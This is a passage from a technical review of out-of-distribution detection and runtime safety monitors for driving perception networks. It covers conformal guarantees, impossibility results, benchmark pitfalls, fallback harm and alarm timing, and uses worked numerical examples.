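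*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) aims to keep the conditional error, or selective risk, P(prediction wrong | confidence above the threshold), at or below α. Standard conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk can increase because a stricter threshold may discard correct predictions, as happened with PSPNet in the driving study. The paper derives a guarantee for this case from the algorithm's stability, roughly how little its threshold changes when one calibration input changes. The guarantee still depends on how well the calibration inputs represent the new ones.

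Adaptive conformal prediction drops that condition by correcting itself during use. At each time t it uses a working miss rate αₜ in place of α. Let eₜ be 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 if it did not. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the working rate and makes the next sets larger; a success raises it slightly and makes them smaller. When αₜ drops below zero the method outputs every possible value and cannot miss, and when αₜ exceeds one it outputs an empty set and must miss. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all T updates gives

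|average of eₜ − α| ≤ (1 + γ)/(γT).

This holds for any sequence of inputs, including OOD ones. With γ = 0.01 and ten images a second, the average over an hour lies within 0.3 percentage points of the target.

The update needs the true value soon after each prediction. A car never receives the correct labels for its camera images, but if it predicts where a pedestrian will be in a second, it can check the prediction a second later. Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) use the method this way in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. They argue that an OOD input is not necessarily dangerous, so they predict the paths of objects and raise an alarm when the predictions violate a formal safety rule. They report that the method recognised most violations in time, even on OOD data, in two case studies, one with a small F1Tenth car among fixed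 obstacles and one with a race car among moving ones.

A low average miss rate over time can still include a fatal run of misses. Suppose a car predicts a region for the position of each nearby pedestrian, with α = 1%, γ = 0.01 and a working rate that starts at 1%. Five minutes of easy driving bring 3,000 successes, each of which raises the working rate by 0.01 percentage points, so the rate reaches 31% and the regions shrink. A pedestrian then runs into the road in an unusual way, and the region misses the true position in 30 consecutive frames. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.99 percentage points, so it is still above 1% after the thirtieth. The car has misjudged the pedestrian's position for three seconds, yet the average miss rate over the whole drive is 0.99%, below the 1% target.

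## Estimating the harm from inputs the detector misses

A manufacturer's training, calibration and test images may include no flooded streets. The bounds in the previous section then don't cover flooded streets, because they assume test data that match the conditions of use. When a car reaches such a street, its safety depends on whether the detector rejects the image and, if not, whether the network labels the water as road. Nobody has measured either, which is the central objection to using OOD scores as safety evidence. How much this matters depends on how often such inputs occur.

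### The rate of accepted errors

Let p be the share of inputs in use that are OOD, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate. Let m be the error rate on OOD inputs that slip through, and e the error rate on accepted familiar inputs. An OOD input causes an accepted error if it occurs (probability p), gets past the detector (1 − d) and receives a wrong output (m). For a familiar input the corresponding probabilities are 1 − p, 1 − f and e. Every input is either OOD or familiar, so the two products add up:

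accepted errors per input = p(1 − d)m + (1 − p)(1 − f)e.

For the earlier example of 1,000 road images, p is 10%, d is 80%, f is 10%, m is 50% and e is 20/810. The formula gives 3%, which matches the 30 accepted errors in 1,000 images. The next table is for a better system, with f = 5%, m = 50% and e = 0.1%. Its hourly figures are for ten images a second.

| Case | p | d | Errors on OOD inputs | Errors on familiar inputs | Total | Accepted errors per hour |
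|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection as good as on the benchmark | 1% | 95% | 0.025% | 0.094% | 0.12% | 43 |
| Real novelties harder to detect | 1% | 50% | 0.250% | 0.094% | 0.34% | 124 |
| No credit for detection | 1% | 0% | 0.500% | 0.094% | 0.59% | 214 |
| More novelties than expected | 10% | 95% | 0.250% | 0.086% | 0.34% | 121 |

If the detector catches only 50% of real novelties, the total nearly triples, even though the benchmark score is still 95%. This can easily happen because a detection rate is an average over the novelties the testers chose. Suppose a detector catches every photograph of a kitchen or a forest but only half of the photographs of unusual vehicles. It scores 95% on a benchmark with nine photographs of kitchens or forests for every photograph of an unusual vehicle, but only 50% on a road where all the novelties are unusual vehicles.

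The value of m also varies with the kind of novelty. The network has no correct label for an object of a class it never learned, so m is 100%. In thin fog, the network may be nearly as accurate as in clear weather, in which case missing the fog does little harm. A monitor that targets the network's errors lowers m and e, even if it leaves d unchanged.

Engineers can measure f and e on labelled familiar data. They can measure d and m only for the kinds of novelty in their test set, and they cannot estimate p from any test set, because its designers choose the mix of familiar and novel inputs. A cautious engineer might therefore give the detector no credit by setting d to zero. The safety claim then depends on bounds for p and m, which the score does not measure.

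Suppose the claim tolerates accepted errors on 0.2% of inputs. Errors on familiar inputs use up 0.094%, which leaves about 0.106% for OOD inputs. If m is 100% and d is zero, p may not exceed about 0.11%. If the engineer could justify a detection rate of 95%, the limit on p would rise twentyfold, to about 2.1%.

### Why the detection rate for unspecified novelty is unknown

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no detector works against every kind of novelty. They treat the detector as a statistical test that decides whether a single input came from the familiar distribution P or from some other distribution Q. They let the score use exact knowledge of P, so poor training cannot explain any failure. They assume only that the score does not identify the input, so different inputs often share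 a score. Under this assumption, there is some Q different from P for which the detection rate equals the false rejection rate at every threshold, which is no better than rejecting inputs at random.

The proof changes which inputs occur without changing the distribution of scores. Suppose that images A, B and C have the same score and that each makes up 10% of inputs under P. Under Q, image C makes up 30%, A and B never occur, and everything else stays the same. Every score is then as common under Q as under P, so any threshold rejects the same share of inputs under both. An image contains millions of pixel values and the score is a single number, so such a change is possible for almost any detector.

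The change is harmless if the network handles C correctly. But if C is an image on which it mislabels a pedestrian, these errors become three times as frequent without producing unusual scores. In the example with p = 1%, a detection rate of 5%, equal to f, gives accepted errors on 0.57% of inputs. The detection rate d can also be lower than f, and it is zero if all the novel inputs score below the threshold. An engineer who gives no credit for detection is therefore assuming the worst case.

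The theorem applies only to tests that examine one input at a time. A monitor that looked at a whole day's driving might notice that C was appearing too often. The theorem also shows only that undetectable distributions exist, not how likely a car is to encounter one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify which OOD distributions matter before they compare detectors.

Generative models estimate how likely an image is under the training distribution P, but they can give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones, so a low likelihood is not a reliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported this for several types of model. After training on photographs of common objects such as dogs and trucks, they gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of those objects.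 *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) still found the problem, and partly trained models mostly detected OOD images better than fully trained ones.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to estimation error. They argue that a distribution of animals and vehicles would never produce a house number, so a perfect model would give house numbers a likelihood of zero and detect them all. Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect model's likelihoods don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and unfamiliar values one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true likelihood flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose mean is far below 0, flags only high values and reaches 0.92. Zhang and colleagues also show that a wrong model can beat the right one when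 familiar and unfamiliar values overlap, as they do here. The two groups mainly disagree about whether the novelties that matter overlap with familiar data. On either view, a good fit to familiar data is not evidence of a high detection rate.

### Learning to detect from familiar data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether more training data would help. They consider an algorithm that trains only on labelled familiar inputs and must learn a rule that classifies familiar inputs correctly and rejects OOD ones. They call OOD detection learnable for a given set of situations if one algorithm, given enough data, comes arbitrarily close to the best available rule in all of them. The situations differ in the familiar distribution, the OOD distribution and the share of OOD inputs, which they treat as unknown.

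Their main tool is a condition on how the lowest achievable risk changes with that share. Because the algorithm sees only familiar data, its rule can't depend on the OOD distribution or on p. The expected risk of what it learns is therefore

(1 − p) × (risk on familiar inputs) + p × (risk on OOD inputs),

which is a straight line in p. If the lowest achievable risk does not also follow a straight line, no algorithm can match it for every p.

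When familiar and OOD inputs overlap, that line is no longer straight. Suppose a wet road and a flooded road sometimes look identical to the camera, and these ambiguous images make up a fifth of the familiar images and a fifth of the OOD ones. The best rule makes no mistakes if no OOD images occur, because it can accept every ambiguous image, or if only OOD images occur, because it can reject them all. When the two kinds are equally common, either choice is wrong on 10% of all images. As the share of OOD images grows, the lowest risk therefore rises from zero to 10% and falls back to zero, instead of following a straight line. Fang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is not learnable across all possible situations, except for trivial families of rules.

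A second theorem covers cases without overlap. It assumes that the available rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into two groups in every possible way. It also assumes that at least one rule rejects each input, and that the number of inputs a rule can accept has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, OOD detection is not learnable, even though a finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable. Roughly, the rules can't divide the inputs in every possible way, so for some pair of distributions no single rule is best on both familiar and OOD inputs.

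For detectors based on common neural networks and softmax scores, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition because it can produce only finitely many images. However, a greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels has 256^1,000,000 possible versions, a number with about 2.4 million digits. If there is only one familiar class, the rules available to the detector must also include nearly every way of dividing these images into two groups. The result guarantees that detection will succeed with enough training data, but it gives a manufacturer no reason to think that a million or even a billion images would be enough.

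Suitable algorithms can learn to detect OOD inputs if all of them are "far OOD", meaning at least some fixed distance from every familiar input. One such algorithm measures the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbours in the training data. With enough data, every familiar input has a close neighbour and no OOD input does. "Near OOD" inputs resemble familiar ones in content or style and may overlap with them, so algorithms may not be able to learn to detect them. Fang and colleagues leave this as an open question, but advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

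### A guarantee that needs unlabelled inputs

The impossibility results assume that the designer has no inputs from the new conditions. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that an algorithm with such inputs, even unlabelled ones, can guarantee that it will accept few inputs it misclassifies, for any new distribution.

Suppose, for example, that a sensor delivers a single number and that the dangerous readings form one unknown interval. All the training readings were harmless, so the interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training readings, or beyond the highest or lowest. Almost every future reading will also fall into some gap, so a system that rejects all the gaps is useless. But if the system accepts a gap, it may meet conditions in which most readings fall there and are dangerous. With a batch of unlabelled readings from the new conditions,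 the system can instead reject only the gaps that contain more than, say, ten of them. It then makes at most ten errors on the batch, and none if the dangerous interval lies in a rejected gap.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier h on n labelled familiar inputs.
2. Look for another classifier c of the same family that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees on more than a share ε of the n new inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
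3. If there is one, reject every input on which h and c disagree, and return to the second step. Otherwise stop.

The proof that few errors remain assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the same family and does not change under the new conditions. If the system accepted inputs that h misclassifies, and these made up more than a share ε of the new inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on them while agreeing on the training data. The algorithm would then have found the true rule, or another classifier that does the same, and continued. It stops after at most 1/ε rounds because each round rejects more than a share ε of the new inputs.

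In the notation of the error formula, the algorithm limits the product (1 − d)m, and nobody has to know d or m. If the new inputs are a representative sample of everything the system meets, familiar or not, ε limits the whole rate of accepted errors and p drops out as well. The algorithm also rejects few familiar inputs. For a family with VC dimension v, with probability at least 1 − δ,

f ≤ (1/n) · [(2v/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)].

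This holds even if an adversary who knows the classifier picks the new inputs.

The main difficulty is the amount of data required. With a VC dimension v of 10, limiting accepted errors to 0.1% and false rejections to 5% with 95% confidence requires about 9.7 million labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones. Modern networks have millions of weights and correspondingly high VC dimensions. With v = 10 million, the same limits require about 18 trillion inputs of each kind. Such worst-case bounds are often pessimistic, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no algorithm can achieve such guarantees with substantially less data.

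The guarantee weakens further if no classifier in the family is perfect. If the best one misclassifies a share η of inputs under both the old and the new conditions, no method can guarantee that the rates of accepted errors and false rejections are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters, and a second model to distinguish training images from the unlabelled test images. The system rejected images that the second model clearly identified as test data. In one test, half of the images were capitals, and in another, half were thousands of nearly identical copies of a few images that the classifier got wrong. With a suitable threshold, the method had few errors and few false rejections in both tests. They compared it with SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain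 without seeing any test images. SelectiveNet had an error rate of only 0.8% on the test with capitals, so unlabelled test data are not always necessary. Its error rate was 77% on the test with copies, because a rule fixed in advance cannot adapt when an image it wrongly accepts is repeated thousands of times.

A car manufacturer using this method would need recordings from new conditions before letting the network drive in them. It could send cars with human drivers into snow, use the unlabelled recordings to decide what to reject, and then release the system for winter driving. Without such recordings, the method offers no protection on the first snowy day. It may also reject most snowy images, because it limits false rejections only for familiar inputs. The method is more practical in a hospital that processes scans in batches. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans that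 show a new disease such as COVID-19. Each scan may look unremarkable alone, but a cluster of similar scans could stand out within a batch, and recognising it would be valuable even after some delay.

### Near and far novelty in experiments

Experiments confirm that near novelties are hard to detect, and that some inputs that look far from the training data to a person are not far from it for a network. Li and colleagues studied how much information the internal features of networks trained on ImageNet contain about whether an input is OOD. They trained a simple classifier on the features with labelled examples of both familiar and OOD images, which no real detector has. Even for the largest network, a version of DINOv2, this "oracle" had an AUROC more than 5 percentage points below perfect when the OOD images came from new classes similar to the familiar ones.

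Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses the features. That claim is slightly too strong, because their oracle was linear and a more flexible one might have separated more of the images. The real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, partly because they gave weight to features that were irrelevant to what made the images novel. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of OOD images were poor for others. Features chosen to detect new object classes made the detector worse at recognising photographs of textures or of wild plants and animals.

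Scores based on a network's outputs have a different problem: an ambiguous input can score like an unfamiliar one. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain objects of several classes, which makes the network's prediction uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Results were close to chance for a set of striped textures, which look little like photographs of objects, because the network's confidence was as high for them as for familiar images. The house numbers that the generative models failed to flag also look very different from the training images to a person.

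The detectors failed almost completely on text. Li and colleagues took a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on sentence pairs from two other collections. At a threshold that rejected 5% of familiar pairs, the uncertainty scores rejected fewer than 5% of the pairs from one collection and fewer than 8% from the other. Whether these misses would cause harm depends on m, since a language model may answer correctly on sentences from a new source.

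With the fourteen image networks mentioned earlier, output-based scores detected less than 40% of OOD images on average. With d = 40%, p = 1%, and m = 100% for objects of unknown classes, the formula gives accepted errors on 0.69% of inputs, nearly six times the 0.12% in the first row of the table.

Training a network on examples of novel inputs mainly helps it detect similar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "OOD". It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Adding familiar examples to the training set may not help. Some detectors measure how uncertain a network is about its own weights. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, this uncertainty shrank as the training set grew, and OOD detection got worse.

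### What driving benchmarks count as a detection

*Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes the first tests on road scenes. It adapts whole-image detectors to single pixels, using networks trained on Cityscapes. Their reported scores on whole images were about 0.95 or more, but all of them did much worse on pixels. In one example, the network labelled a flooded road as road, and the OOD score was low. In another, it labelled an Indian auto-rickshaw as a car, with an OOD score similar to those of the real cars nearby. A detection rate counts these two misses equally, but the flooded road is the more serious one, because a car that avoids other cars would probably avoid the rickshaw too.

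In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) retrained a Cityscapes network to be uncertain about objects from everyday photographs, then used a second classifier to discard false alarms. Together, these steps cut the number of detection errors by 52% compared with the best baseline. Part of this gain came from fewer false alarms, so it does not translate directly into a detection rate.

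More recent networks do much better. In the 2024 competition described earlier, one network roughly matched the benchmark values of d = 95% and f = 5% assumed above. But the share of pixels detected can differ greatly from the share of objects detected. Suppose a test contains fifty large objects of 1,900 pixels each and fifty small or distant ones of 100 pixels each. A detector that finds all the large objects and none of the others detects 95% of the pixels but only 50% of the objects.

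Chan and colleagues counted a predicted object as correct if it shared a single pixel with a real unknown object. They chose this rule to overlook as few hazards as possible, but it is generous to the detector, because one detected pixel may not be enough for a car to determine an obstacle's size or where it ends.

The test images can also make a detector look better than it is. One of the two test sets that Chan and colleagues used had only 30 images, with objects from other photographs pasted into street scenes. Angus and colleagues had criticised an earlier collection of this kind because the pasted animals were the wrong size and had hard edges. A detector might react to the edges and miss a real animal. Angus and colleagues also note that one method in their comparison, ODIN, had an unfair advantage because it needs OOD images to set one of its parameters.

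Some benchmarks count any other dataset as OOD, even one the network can handle. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for a network that finds objects in Cityscapes images. The monitor counts how many internal units have values outside their usual range. The paper uses KITTI photographs as one set of OOD images, but these also show streets in a German city. In the driving study by Henriksson and colleagues, two of three Cityscapes networks met both requirements on all the KITTI images. A monitor that rejected every KITTI image would have a perfect detection rate on this benchmark, but in use it might mostly discard correct predictions.

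### Restricting the claim to named shifts

A manufacturer can respond to the impossibility results by claiming detection only for listed kinds of shift, such as fog or lost cargo. The OOD term of the formula then becomes a sum with one term for each kind, each with its own p, d and m, plus a remainder for everything else. The following numbers are invented.

| Kind of input | p | d | m | Accepted errors |
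|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.6% | 95% | 50% | 0.015% |
| Lost cargo | 0.3% | 90% | 80% | 0.024% |
| Everything else unfamiliar | 0.1% | 0% | 100% | 0.100% |

The remainder makes up only a tenth of the unfamiliar inputs but accounts for more than two thirds of the errors on unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts. Improving the fog detector further would hardly change the total.

This approach works well for the named kinds because engineers can collect examples and bound each detection rate with the methods of the previous section. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 95% of lost cargo, they need 59 independent encounters with no misses. Theory also supports the approach. Fang and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule can be nearly the best on both the familiar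 data and every OOD distribution under consideration. A short list of OOD distributions makes this condition much easier to satisfy.

The names have to be specific, because a detection rate for "fog" averages over thin and dense fog, and a detector may catch only one of them. Good results on the listed kinds are also weak evidence about other kinds, because features and training examples transferred poorly between novelties in Li and colleagues' experiments. A restricted claim therefore accurately reflects what the tests cover, but it does not protect the car from unlisted hazards, such as a flooded street.

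### Using field data to bound the share of novelties

The remainder matters less if it is rare, and a fleet can collect evidence about that. The detector's own rejections are not enough. The share of inputs that it rejects is pd + (1 − p)f, and many combinations of p and d give the same value. Suppose that f is 5% and that the fleet's detectors reject 5.9% of all inputs. With m = 50% and e = 0.1% as before, each of these cases fits the observation:

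| Detection rate d | Share of OOD inputs p | Accepted errors per input |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.59% |
| 10% | 18% | 8.2% |

An engineer who assumes the benchmark detection rate holds would find the rejections reassuring in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to examine inputs that the detector accepted.

People can estimate p by checking a random sample of encounters, regardless of the detector's output. If 3,000 independent encounters include no OOD inputs, then with 95% confidence p is below 0.1%, and so is the rate of accepted errors caused by OOD inputs, even if the detector misses every OOD input (d = 0) and every miss leads to an error (m = 100%). People can also look directly for harmful errors among accepted inputs, which bounds the rate of such errors without separate estimates of p, d and m. The checkers need better information than the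 network had, such as other sensors or a later view of the same scene, or they may miss the same objects.

Fleet operators can estimate how often they will encounter kinds of scene they have never recorded. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 20 kinds occur only once in 10,000 independent encounters, the probability that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 0.2%. This is the closest thing to a measurement of novelty that nobody has specified in advance, but the result depends on how finely people divide the kinds.

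Field data therefore remove much of the objection for conditions like those in which the fleet drove. They don't cover changes after the recording ends, such as a new type of vehicle or the first flood in a city. They also can't establish very low rates, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave for software.

### Combining different detectors

Two detectors that each miss 20% of a given type of novel input will together miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same inputs. Li and colleagues tested a simple combination that added the Mahalanobis distance between internal features to a softmax score. It helped some networks detect textures, but had no clear advantage with plants and animals or with new object classes. More elaborate combinations did not consistently beat the single scores either.

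Part of the reason is that a network computes its outputs from its features. If an unfamiliar object produces the same final features as a familiar one, it also gets the same outputs and the same score from any detector that uses only those features or outputs. Detectors that use different information can help more. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, for example, simple image statistics detected the noisy images that a monitor based on the network's features mostly missed. A radar sensor might also detect an obstacle that looks like road to a camera.

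Combining two detectors can raise the false alarm rate if the system rejects an input whenever either one flags it. Two detectors that each reject 5% of familiar inputs will together reject between 5% and 10% of them. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues also still applies. Two detectors whose results feed into a single score count as one detector in the proof, so the combination will fail on some distribution. If each detector catches a specific kind of novel input 80% of the time, an engineer can safely claim that the combination catches at least 80%. The true rate could be anything up to 100%, and only tests on examples of that kind can narrow the range.

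## Accounting for what happens after a rejection

A detector, or a combination of detectors, makes a car safer only if the car's response to a rejection is safer than acting on the rejected prediction. Selective risk does not measure this. A car that rejects an image can brake safely on an empty street, but braking on a motorway with a lorry close behind may cause a crash. In an emergency-braking system such as SMIRK, discarding a doubtful pedestrian detection would be dangerous if the car then drove on.

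### How harmless a fallback has to be

Let a be the share of inputs on which the system accepts an error, r the share it rejects, H the average harm from an accepted error and F the average harm that follows a rejection. Then

expected harm per input = aH + rF.

F covers any harm the fallback causes and the harm that still occurs when the fallback is unavailable, too slow or unsuccessful.

In the first case of the previous section, 1% of inputs were OOD, the detector caught 95% of them, and the network was wrong on half. The detector prevents errors on 0.475% of inputs. It rejects 5.9% of inputs, most of them familiar, or about twelve for each error it prevents. This ignores any errors the network would have made on the rejected familiar images. If F is more than about a twelfth of H, the car is safer without the detector. If only 0.1% of inputs are OOD, the detector rejects about 107 inputs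 for each error it prevents, so the fallback has to be even safer for the detector to reduce overall harm.

Engineers can keep F small by choosing a mild response. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) mentions switching to alternate systems and restricting operation. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h harms almost nobody, but it may not be enough if a pedestrian is just ahead. Guerin and colleagues measure lost progress separately, as availability cost.

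### From the score to the manoeuvre

The fallback also has to finish in time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The times in this table are invented.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The camera takes the next image | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| The network and the detector process it | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Two more images confirm the alarm | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
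| The planner decides to brake | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| The brakes build up pressure | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
| The car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² | 1.98 s | 13.8 m |

The car needs about 23 metres to stop, including nine before it starts to slow down. If the pedestrian is 21 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 18 km/h. Without the two confirming images, it would stop after 20 metres. If the fallback is a human who needs five seconds to look up and take over, the car travels 69 metres before anyone brakes.

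Computing the score usually takes little of this time. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, measured 2.5 milliseconds per image for a group of five small networks whose disagreement serves as the score. A method based on maps of the network's attention took about a hundred times as long, which would use up several frames. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots whose models turn images and instructions into actions, warns that the time spent diagnosing a problem may itself cause the collision. It describes one method that produces an OOD signal in under 0.1 seconds and can then return the robot to an earlier state, which a moving car cannot do.

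### False rejections over an hour of driving

At ten frames a second, a false rejection rate of 5% on familiar frames means 1,800 false rejections an hour, or one every two seconds. A car that braked each time would be unusable. One remedy is to raise an alarm only after several consecutive rejections. How well this works depends on whether false rejections occur independently or in runs. The last column of the table assumes that they come in runs of 20 frames, for example whenever the car passes through the shadow of a bridge.

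| Rejections needed for an alarm | Minimum added delay | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, runs of 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1,800 | 90 |
| 3 in a row | 0.2 s | 4.5 | 90 |
| 5 in a row | 0.4 s | 0.01 | 90 |

Requiring three rejections in a row before raising an alarm reduces the false alarm rate by a factor of 400, from 5% to 0.0125% (0.05³), if frames are independent, but it removes no false alarms if false rejections come in runs of 20 frames.

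The average delay is also longer than the minimum. If the detector has an 80% chance of rejecting each frame that shows a novel object, independently of the other frames, the first rejection comes after 1.25 frames on average and the first run of three rejections ends after 4.8, a difference of about 0.35 seconds. If the detector rejected exactly two of every three consecutive frames, the alarm would never trigger.

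In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested this kind of filter on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in the CARLA simulator. Their monitor reads the messages between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules 20 times a second, and learns from simulated crashes to predict a collision within the next three seconds. They compared it with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce the messages from crash-free driving. The autoencoder gives high scores to messages it reproduces badly, so it is closer to an OOD detector than their monitor is. Both monitors used thresholds meant to give a false alarm rate of 5% per frame.

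In the highway test, other cars cut in or braked suddenly, and 25 of 75 runs ended in a crash. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Monitor | Frames needed for an alarm | Crash runs with an alarm (of 25) | Crash-free runs with an alarm (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEye | 1 | 25 | 42 |
| EvoEye | 3 in a row | 25 | 39 |
| Autoencoder | 1 | 24 | 50 |
| Autoencoder | 3 in a row | 18 | 43 |

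Runs lasted about 22 seconds on average, so even a seemingly low false alarm rate per frame produced an alarm in most crash-free runs. The filter barely helped. EvoEye's false alarm rate in this test works out at about 7% of frames. If its false alarms had been independent, about six of the crash-free runs would have contained three in a row, but 39 did. For the autoencoder, the filter removed seven false alarms and six correct ones. It worked somewhat better at a simulated intersection, where it reduced the number of crash-free runs with a false alarm from EvoEye from 26 to 18 out of 33, and removed seven of 98 correct alarms. All of these runs put the car in difficult traffic, so ordinary driving would probably cause fewer false alarms.

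Cheng and colleagues also measured how early the warnings came. On the highway, EvoEye's median warning came 4.2 seconds before the crash. That is ample time to brake, but they label frames more than three seconds before a crash as safe. EvoEye also raised alarms in 42 of 50 crash-free runs, so some of these early warnings were probably luck. At the intersection, its median warning came 2.8 seconds before the crash. A simple rule that divides the distance to another vehicle by the closing speed raised an alarm in every run that ended in a crash, but its median warning came only 1.1 seconds before. The rule's precision of 75% equals the share of runs that ended in a crash, so it must also have raised an alarm in every crash-free run.

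### Predicting when a simulated car will leave the road

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder to images from a car's front camera. The researchers added rain, snow and nightfall to the Udacity driving simulator and collected 765 episodes in which a car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle's false alarm rate in normal driving was 1%.

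Grewal and colleagues later compared it with newer methods on 265 failures of a network that steers a car along a simulated road at a constant 30 miles per hour. Some failures happened in severe weather or darkness, some in milder weather, and some in sunshine because of faults the researchers had put into the network. The table gives averages over these three groups. Recall is the share of failures that were predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

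| Method | 1 second before: recall, precision | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among 50 networks | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 84%, 89% |
| Disagreement among 5 networks | 100%, 81% | 97%, 81% | 84%, 71% |
| SelfOracle | 94%, 67% | 79%, 60% | 64%, 53% |
| ThirdEye (attention maps) | 93%, 25% | 89%, 25% | 82%, 24% |

The three-second column matters most, because earlier work in this simulator suggests that three seconds are enough to avoid a failure at this speed. All the methods did worse at three seconds. In severe weather, the group of 50 networks still predicted every failure three seconds ahead, but in milder weather its recall fell from 100% at two seconds to 70% at three. SelfOracle predicted only 41% of the failures of faulty networks three seconds ahead, presumably because the sunny images resembled those it was trained on.

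The simulated cars did not slow down or change course after a warning, so these results measure the alarms but don't show whether they would prevent failures. The precision figures would also be much lower in ordinary traffic, where failures are rarer. A monitor that checks one-second windows with a false alarm rate of 1% raises 36 false alarms an hour. If the car would leave the road once in 100 hours, that is 3,600 false alarms for each failure.

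False alarms do far less harm during development, where they waste a short simulation instead of making a real car brake. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri et al., 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that uses a forecaster to find near misses in simulated drives that ended safely. Foresee extracts the risky few seconds, slightly changes another vehicle's model or steering, and runs the scene again. In a study of 34,416 simulations, it exposed 38% more failures than the same procedure guided by SelfOracle and 129% more than one guided by random choice. Engineers can then fix the failures Foresee finds, so the car relies less on the detector.

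### When an alarm comes too late

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, asked whether OOD alarms come early enough to prevent accidents. They used a simulated robot arm whose network had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to pick up a box and move it to a target. In familiar conditions the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. They then made the box larger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the table's edge or made it move by itself, and recorded 100 attempts for each change. They counted an attempt as dangerous if the arm dropped the object from more than 10 centimetres.

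One of the three detectors compared the current state of the arm and box with states from training. Another predicted the next several states, and the third, PEDM, predicted the next state from the current one and the arm's action. These two raised an alarm when their predictions were wrong. All three did well by the usual measure, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 for separating changed from unchanged conditions.

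The fallback was to freeze the arm. To find the latest moment when freezing would still prevent the accident, the researchers replayed each dangerous attempt repeatedly, stopping the arm one step earlier each time until the accident no longer happened. They counted a detection only if the alarm came by that moment.

| Change | Dangerous attempts | Preventable by freezing | Detected in time by PEDM |
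|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 81% |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 75% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% |

For the moving box, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 but gave a timely alarm in only 29% of dangerous attempts. Freezing could have prevented 27 of those 68 accidents, so even a perfect detector would have given a timely alarm in only 40% of them. With the heavier box, freezing could have prevented every accident, but some changes become apparent only once the arm handles the object.

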